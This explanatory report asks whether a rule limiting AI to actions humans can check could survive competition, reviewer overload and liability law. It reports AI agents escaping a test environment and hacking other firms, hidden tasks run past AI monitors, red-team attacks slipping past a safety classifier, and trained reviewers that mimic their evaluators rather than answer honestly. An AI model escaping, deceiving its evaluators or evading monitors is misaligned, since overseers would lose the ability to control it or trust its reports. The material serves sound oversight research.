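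The example assumes that the firm cares only about its average result. Managers who would lose their jobs after an accident might be more careful than the example predicts, while a firm that would go bankrupt long before paying $1 billion might be less careful. Courts and regulators would also have to turn the 40% into actual payments, which is much harder than calculating it when everyone knows the odds.

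### Adding a rival

If two such firms compete for the same customers, one that skips checking can offer a faster and cheaper service, so it takes business from a rival that checks. If neither firm checks, neither has this advantage, and they pass much of the saving on to customers through lower prices. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, before it pays for any harm to others.

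| | Rival restrained | Rival unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrained** | Firm 6, rival 6 | Firm 2, rival 10 |
| **Firm unchecked** | Firm 10, rival 2 | Firm 4, rival 4 |

If its rival holds back, a firm can raise its profit from 6 to 10 by deploying AI that no one can check. If the rival has already deployed such AI, the firm can raise its profit from 2 to 4 by doing the same. Unchecked deployment is more profitable in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both firms choose it and earn 4. Each would have earned 6 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

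Outsiders do worse than either firm. Two unchecked firms together earn $8 million and impose $20 million of expected harm on others, while two restrained firms earn $12 million and impose none. The single firm in the earlier example chose between a high profit and a lower one, but these two end up with less profit as well as more risk. Both would therefore benefit from a rule that bound them equally.

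The outcome changes if unchecked systems often fail their owners. Suppose such failures cost an unchecked firm an average of $5 million a year. A lone defector then earns $5 million, less than the $6 million it would get by holding back, and if both firms defect, each loses $1 million. Both firms will therefore check their systems without outside pressure. If failures cost only $3 million, a lone defector earns $7 million, so defecting is still worthwhile for one firm. The second firm would earn $1 million by defecting too and $2 million by continuing to check, so probably one firm will check and the other won't.

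This kind of failure has cost companies money. Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm consistently overvalued houses. Zillow owned the houses, so it had a strong financial reason to want the prices checked, but losses still built up before it stopped buying.

Customers can change the outcome too. If they pay a restrained firm an extra $5 million a year, it earns $11 million when its rival is also restrained and $7 million when its rival is not. In both cases, that is more than it would earn without restraint. This works only if customers can tell which firm really checks its AI. If an unchecked firm can collect the same $5 million by claiming to check, every payoff rises equally and both firms defect as before.

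The table covers a single decision, and firms that expect to compete for years may behave differently. It also assumes a large gain from defecting. If a lone defector earned only 6.1, the cost of setting up an unchecked service might deter a firm.

### What the race models add

Economists and AI researchers have studied a closely related problem, in which each developer gains by moving fast but all of them share the danger. In a 2016 model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed that the value of being first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. The model assumes that each developer chooses how much risk to take only once, whereas real developers can watch a rival and change course.

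*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that deploy AI no one can check. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

If that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing is unstable and the firms pace themselves, meaning the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

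Suppose both firms' profits would grow five percentage points a year faster if they both raced than if they both paced, and that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. Both firms are better off pacing only if that risk is at least about 5%. Even then they may race, because each wants to get ahead of the other.

The result is more hopeful than the two-firm table because the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model destroys the firms' own profits, so a large enough danger makes them careful. In the $10 million example, the harm falls on other people. If neither firm had to pay for that harm, raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion would not change either firm's choice. Companies may therefore avoid actions that could destroy the whole industry but still take ones that could ruin a town.

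Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A company could gain such a hidden lead by deploying unreleased models internally.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gets the full benefit of moving faster but counts only its own share of the added danger. In the model, the racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

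These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition to make the labs choose that speed, so the model can't show that real labs race this hard. It is still useful for estimating how much slower they would go under a common rule if the other assumptions held. The model covers the speed of research and leaves out whether anyone can check an AI's actions, although a lab that had to check everything would presumably move more slowly.

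For a developer thinking of adopting a verifiable-only rule alone, the most relevant result is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, which matters because many race models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models two equal competitors such as the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be racing.

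Experiments give some idea of how people behave in such a race. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice pays more in that round whatever the rival does, but every unsafe choice raises the chance that the company will lose all its earnings when the race ends. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the players do not know which round will be the last.

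*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants took more risks when they were losing, and that they responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in a game don't have employees, lawyers or regulators, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companies. Still, the finding suggests that a restrained developer will find its rule hardest to keep after a rival has pulled ahead, when the rule has already set it back.

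### What happens to those who fall behind

A firm that earns less each year also has less to spend on chips and researchers, so a small disadvantage could grow. But *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think that careful people can keep up. It considers a case in which AI systems with harmful goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%.

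Suppose people split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. Each group can "steal" the AI systems' strategies for gaining influence, such as investing in factories or buying land. "Stealing" a strategy means only copying it. Each group should then end up with as much influence as the AI systems, which leaves people with 99% of the total. The influence has to be of a kind that people can use later for whatever they decide they want. Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor.

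A verifiable-only rule makes the copying harder. If an unrestrained company's AI designs a working chip factory that no engineer understands, the rule forbids a restrained company to build one like it. Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the post, raised the similar objection that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano replied that an aligned AI could gather useful resources for people who could not tell which resources would help. That would work if people had an AI they could trust, but the rule is meant for a world where they can't be sure they have one.

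Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important in his view is that people might be able to build capable AI but not aligned AI. Another, which is close to the case of a rule limiting AI to actions people can check, is that people may care how they acquire resources, and a competitor without such scruples could pull ahead. He thinks strong scruples would probably break the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous".

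The larger the advantage, the sooner the careful majority would be in trouble. Suppose the companies that ignore the rule start with 1% of an industry and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 6%. They would need about 124 years to match the others' combined size. If they doubled in size every year instead, they would need just over seven.

In the slow case, courts, regulators and other companies have plenty of time to respond. Even in the fast case, the careful companies start with nearly all the resources. Christiano points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful, so it doesn't have to copy the minority to compete with it. This works only while the careful companies are the majority and can find out what the others are doing.

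### What people inside the labs report

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", according to the full text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

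Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out. It had 1,224 a day later. Fortune (2026) lists among the signers Anthropic's Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. People in these jobs help decide how fast their companies move, so their account of the pressure is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

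The statement is still testimony rather than measurement, since nobody in it estimates how much a company would lose by slowing down. Blaming competition is also convenient for a company that would like to continue anyway. Established companies might even gain from government limits, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect those companies and their profits. The statement is about the pace of AI development in general, so it only indirectly supports a rule limiting AI to actions people can check.

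One signer, John Schulman, thought companies didn't have to wait for a government. Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the lab Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

The reported pressure is easy to believe because so much money is at stake. About 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). American labs and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. That fear matters for any national law, because a US law could bind OpenAI and Anthropic without binding their Chinese competitors.

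Competition does not prevent every pause that sets a developer back, however. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reports. But OpenAI acted after a failure that had embarrassed it in public. In such cases an unchecked system harms its own developer, so the developer has more to gain than lose by checking it.

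### Slow adoption and demanding buyers

Some economists expect AI to spread slowly, in which case the advantage of unchecked deployment might be small for years. In 2025 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity across the US economy by at most 0.66% over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%. He argued that many tasks are hard to automate because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier described a "J-curve", in which companies must spend years reorganising their work around a new technology before they benefit from it. Catalini and colleagues discuss both arguments, and they include systems for checking AI among the things a company has to build first.

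Even if firms gain slowly on average, a few could still gain a lot. AI developers may gain the most, because they can use their own models without waiting for customers to adapt. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. Slow adoption by hospitals and steelmakers would do little to reduce the pressure on a lab that uses AI to build its next AI.

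Buyers may also refuse work they can't check. The first AI products to become popular were chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code. People can judge the output of all three within seconds, and Catalini and colleagues think this helped make them popular. They also expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with reliable evidence of where it came from and who approved it. If they are right, a company could earn more by checking, as in the version of the two-firm table where customers pay an extra $5 million.

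*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. In the model, competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model. For example, a hospital might press its software vendor hard for reliability, while little of that pressure, or of the money the hospital pays, reaches the developer of the underlying AI.

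Buyers can also be wrong about what they are getting. Catalini and colleagues warn that if careful and careless work look the same, buyers will not pay extra for careful work, and cheap unchecked work will drive it out. Sometimes the buyer doesn't know that AI did the work. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce more and hide it from their managers. These employees get credit for the extra output while their employers take on a risk they don't know about.

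Even a well-informed buyer mainly wants protection from its own losses. A customer of the firm in the $10 million example would pay for a service that rarely breaks down, but it has no more financial reason than the firm to pay to remove a 1% chance of harm to strangers.

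## Can human checking keep up with AI output?

A company that follows a verifiable-only rule needs people to assess what its AI proposes, but the AI can write proposals faster than people can read them. When reviewers fall behind, the company can hold the work back or let them approve proposals unread. Approving them unread is cheaper, and the records may look the same as if someone had read them.

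### Signatures and checks

A signature shows that a named person approved an action, but that person has checked the action only if they worked out what it will do. An engineer who studies a payroll change for an hour leaves the same log entry as one who clicks "approve" after four seconds, so both comply with a rule that counts entries.

A heavy workload can lead people to approve work without properly checking it, even when no one intends to cheat. An engineer who must review 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The same can happen in war. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut some decisions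 from hours to minutes, and said that the person making the final decision often lacks the time or information to challenge the system.

More reviewers would help with only part of this problem. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a second reviewer may catch what a tired one missed, but more review doesn't help if the reviewers don't understand the system well enough to recognise the failure. The paper also describes automated systems that include a person only "to check a box", with no real room for that person's judgement.

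### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Governments have relied for years on people to approve what algorithms recommend. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. An agency can escape such a restriction by adding a person who approves whatever the algorithm recommends. Another fourteen stress that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

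Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and look less carefully for oneself. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States do often overrule algorithms that assess defendants, but usually to detain people the algorithm would have released, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is Black.

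Explanations don't reliably help people check AI output. In some experiments, they made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green's second objection is that a human approver shields the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the three companies behind the technology blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A verifiable-only rule that relied on signatures could have the same effect, because a junior reviewer could be blamed for mistakes caused by a workload that the company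 had set.

Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official can't test such a prediction right away, whereas an engineer can test a payroll change on a copy of the system. Some results are also more encouraging. An evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overruled many of its errors. In some experiments, people also do better when they must commit to their own answer before seeing the algorithm's.

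Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. A verifiable-only rule could similarly require evidence of how many errors the reviewers catch.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on people who supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

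Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

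Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses an AI classifier to block risky actions. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams, so the agent no longer asks them about each action.

The study supported a product that Anthropic was about to promote. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own company's data may be more careful. But in Anthropic's records of real use, users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that they approve out of habit. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. By June 2026, though, 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

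A verifiable-only rule that requires a person to approve every command could therefore provide less safety than an automated filter, while appearing to provide more. A rule that required a few considered decisions would probably get more real checking than one that required hundreds of clicks. In the records, when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often reject a plan because they wanted something else, not because they saw a danger, but they have at least read it.

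### The company that doubled its code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 changes.

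Average output rose from 21 changes a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. They are confident that AI increased output but less sure by how much, because developers chose when to start using it.

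Human review did not keep pace. The number of changes at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

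Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the work:

| What a person did | Of every 100 changes before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so they had not stopped checking. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Silent approvals are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, or may not have read it at all.

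The study found no sudden drop in quality. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The study warns that these measures miss many defects and hard-to-maintain code. Someone must notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it, and people were looking at less of the code.

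The flat figures have at least three possible explanations. Human review may never have caught much, so the company lost little by doing less of it. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or the faults may not have surfaced yet. The study can't distinguish between these, but it does show that a company under pressure to produce more let human review decline, and that its headline measure recorded only the gain in output. This was one company with unusually generous access to AI tools, so others may not see such large gains.

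### Supervising agents in detail

The problem is worse with agents that act continuously. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He told the senators that agents act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done.

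Simple arithmetic supports Painter's point about detailed supervision. If a thousand agents each acted once a minute and each action took a minute to check, a thousand people would have to do nothing else. But people could still approve an agent's plan and the few actions that would be hard to undo, provided that the agent can't do serious harm between approvals.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the same hearing that checking could get much harder (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that if companies automate AI research, people would resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on AI-generated explanations to understand it. A board can't check its managers' work if everything it knows about the company comes from them. Kokotajlo put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about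 50%.

Some researchers at the leading labs say they are already losing touch with the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also examines Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Under the definition used for that estimate, a person supervises the work and approves the results but does not have to understand them. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before the output becomes too difficult for an expert to follow. If so, much of the unchecked work could still be checked if a company hired more people or produced less.

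Some organisations don't have enough staff to check what AI does. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person involved "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would instead give agents as few permissions as possible and monitor the networks they run on. That limits the damage an agent can do, but people still don't check its individual actions.

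### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for screening job applicants and assessing credit. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand what they can and can't do, interpret their output correctly, and spot when something has gone wrong. That person must be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system, and should stay aware of automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

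As written, this requires much more than a signature, but Article 14 mainly regulates the system's design. It requires that a person be able to understand and intervene, but sets no minimum for how often they must succeed. Bodkin and colleagues note that it also leaves unclear how much understanding is enough. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act offers no evidence for its assumption that oversight is effective. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since Green found that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

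The duty was to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, some until 2 December 2027 and the rest until 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators will have little experience enforcing Article 14 before 2028, so anyone who copies its wording into a verifiable-only rule sooner will have to do so without knowing how well it works.

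### Testing the reviewers

A regulator could test whether reviewers check AI output or just sign it off by having the company plant known faults in the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and record how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 14 in 100, their approval would be very weak evidence that the work was sound. Planted faults have to resemble real ones, though, and reviewers might learn to recognise them.

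Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a new way of training a model, and questions the people responsible for it. They have to explain the work without help from an AI, in a session that resembles the oral defence of a thesis. If they can't, development that depends on the work stops until they can. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release products.

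The audit would cover only a sample, so it would take less work than reviewing everything, and the prospect of being audited gives people a reason to read what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. Nobody has shown that such audits work at a leading lab. The audits also would not require people to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain it. A team could therefore pass by knowing how it trained a model, without knowing what the model will do.

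### When a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for ways of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Such supervision can still work when judging an answer is much easier than finding it. Someone who could never factor a 50-digit number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them with a calculator. Similarly, the proof checker Lean can check a proof without having to find it.

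A weaker judge can also succeed with an advantage that the stronger system lacks, such as a laboratory measurement the system can't influence or an equally strong opponent who points out the system's mistakes. Neither helps much when the judge has only the system's own account, as with the steelmaker's ten-year plan.

Experiments so far give limited support. In a 2024 study that Bodkin and colleagues cite as progress, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate helped most when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not seen, and results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a leading lab using such methods in production.

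Labs do use a simpler arrangement, in which one AI reviews another's actions. METR tested it by giving agents a hidden task alongside an ordinary one, while another model tried to spot agents doing the hidden task. The reviewer's performance depended on its strength relative to the agent, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A company that tested its AI reviewer against last year's agent would therefore have to test it again against this year's.

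Some deliberate attacks also get through. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work to see whether Anthropic's classifier would block them. The classifier missed 12% of these actions at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the classifier should miss a smaller share in ordinary use.

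AI code review creates some extra work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, but 89% had to judge whether AI comments on those changes were valid. The survey found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code. However, it could not establish cause and effect, and teams may adopt AI review because they are already overwhelmed.

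### Reviewers that share the AI's errors

Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 5% of its code changes, and an AI reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any kind of mistake, 0.5% of changes get through with a serious mistake. Now suppose half the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, perhaps because they learned the same wrong rule about overtime pay. The reviewer misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, so 2.75% of changes get through with a serious mistake, more than five times as many.

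The company may not find out. If it tests the reviewer on known mistakes, it will record a 10% miss rate and conclude that the system is safe. Adding three copies of the reviewer would produce four approvals, but the copies would share its misunderstanding. People who see four approvals are also likely to check less carefully.

Anthropic's test suggests that even people and software tend to miss the same things. The human testers caught six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

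A reviewing model from a different developer might make fewer of the same errors, though models trained on similar text could still have many in common. Checking the output against separate evidence is a better safeguard. For example, the company can run the new payroll software on last month's hours and compare the result with what it paid. That can expose a wrong overtime rule even if both models missed it.

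### Why good feedback can't guarantee honesty

Training an AI reviewer to be honest might not avoid these problems, because an honest reporter and a dishonest one could both pass the training, as in the SmartVault example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that formalizes this worry.

They model the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which the developers can't observe. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" is an AI that gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable. In one example, engineers train an AI to judge whether code is correct, using code simple enough for them to label without error. An AI that has learned to recognise correct code and one that has learned to predict the engineers' verdict will both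 get perfect scores. The two will give different answers only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineers to see.

The theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation outside it, and the training method doesn't favor one AI over another that performs equally well. Training may then produce the evaluation simulator. More error-free feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because both AIs are already consistent with all of it.

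The problem is worse when feedback is flawed. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that gets the best possible score is an evaluation simulator, because repeating those mistakes scores higher than telling the truth.

The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. Real training methods may favour honest AIs over dishonest ones that score equally well, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, but nobody has shown that they do. Developers could also examine the model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which they acknowledge may not hold for an advanced AI.

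Under a verifiable-only rule, this makes an AI reviewer's objections more useful than its approvals. An engineer can check a warning that a change will leave night workers unpaid, but can judge an assurance that the change is fine only by the reviewer's record on easier cases. A company could use AI reviewers to decide what people check first, but if it let AI approval replace human checking, it would be relying on the AI's judgment of the consequences.

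### Will the checkable share grow or shrink?

Formal proof, where it applies, reduces both the effort of checking and the amount of work a company has to give up under the rule. AI now writes many of the proofs, so people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. The same approach can cover software if someone can state exactly what it should do, such as "no employee's pay falls below the legal minimum". Nobody can write such a statement for "this steel plant will still be a good investment in ten years", so proof will make the rule less of a burden for mathematicians and some programmers but do little for the steelmaker.

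Better tools for testing and summarising changes should reduce the work each check takes, but AI output can grow enough to cancel the gain. Suppose a company's AI writes 1,000 changes a month and its staff can check them all. A year later the AI writes 3,000 a month and the staff, with better tools, can check 1,500. The rule then makes the company hold back half of what it could release, while a rival not bound by the rule can release everything. The company would lose less than half the value if it checked the most valuable changes first. Some of the extra code may also be worth little, but He and colleagues had no way to measure this.

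The company in that study kept up by having work bypass human reviewers. A binding rule would prohibit that, giving companies a reason to ask their AI for shorter changes, or for designs that are slightly slower but easy to follow. Checking might then improve faster than it has without a rule.

The supply of capable reviewers could shrink. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster on average. People have usually learned to review code by writing and repairing it for years. If AI takes over that work, companies may have fewer people who can replace today's experts when they retire. Checking would then cost more, as in the model by Catalini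 and colleagues, where experience takes years to build.

There is still little evidence of an actual shortage. The experiments measured skills over a short period, and the pool of reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied grew by half. However, they cite earlier research in which AI-assisted programming left more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced people. The number of actions that people can check will probably rise, but the share of AI output that they do check will probably fall, except where a proof or an easily run test can do most of the checking.

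Companies could slow the loss of skill by having junior staff do some work without AI. That costs money now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to a rival that hires the trained reviewer. A company acting alone therefore has a reason to leave the training to others.

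## Could liability make unchecked deployment unprofitable?

In the $10 million example, the firm would start checking its AI if it expected to bear more than 40% of the harm. Liability could make it bear that much, but only if victims could prove their case and the firm could pay them.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Suppose an AI rewrites the control software for a power grid. The grid company runs its usual tests, finds nothing wrong and installs the new version. Four months later, an unusual pattern of demand leads the software to cut power to a hospital, and patients die. Nobody at the company could have predicted this, because nobody there understood the rewrite.

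According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, the patients' families could win a negligence claim only by showing that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. They would struggle to name a precaution the company failed to take, because it can say that it ran every test the industry knows how to run. US courts do not generally count leaving the software uninstalled as a reasonable precaution, so the company would probably pay nothing.

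Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. The company would have to pay if the software caused the blackout, even if every expert agreed that no one could have foreseen it. US courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. To qualify, an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A court would therefore ask whether people knew that AI-written grid software was dangerous in general, not whether the company foresaw this particular blackout.

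Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He points out that strict liability spares courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Negligence liability gives companies a reason to adopt only well-established safety practices, and no established practice makes very capable AI reliable. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better practices, which could include better ways to check what its AI does.

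Critics worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. A company that pays for all the harm its AI causes but collects only part of the benefit might be too cautious. Weil would subsidise the useful work directly, because excusing companies from paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy.

Companies can't escape either kind of liability just by blaming the AI. US law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer its chatbot gave, rejecting the airline's argument that it was a separate entity. A California law, AB 316, rules out the defence that the AI acted on its own. But defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they took ordinary care, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

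People harmed by an AI cannot rely on the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI cannot commit one because it currently has no legal duties to breach.

### Is it careless to deploy what nobody can check?

The families could argue instead that the careless act was installing software nobody understood. Even without foreseeing the hospital blackout, the company could have known that it couldn't rule one out.

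This argument works best when checking was possible. If a qualified engineer could have found the fault in a week, the families have an ordinary negligence case, because they can name a precaution that would have kept the power on. If no engineer could have found it, more review would not have helped, and only keeping the old software would have prevented the outage. Negligence law is therefore weakest when checking is impossible, which is when a rule limiting AI to verifiable actions matters most.

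A court that wanted to go further could use a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the $10 million example, restraint costs the firm $4 million a year and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so unchecked deployment is careless. But the court would need to know that the accident had a 1% chance of happening and would do $1 billion of harm, and it would also have to accept restraint as a precaution.

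Legislators could make this easier. In many US states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law aims to prevent that kind of harm. If a law required a qualified person to check changes to grid software, the families could use the missing check to prove negligence. They would still have to show that a check would have prevented the blackout, unless the law banned installing software that nobody could check.

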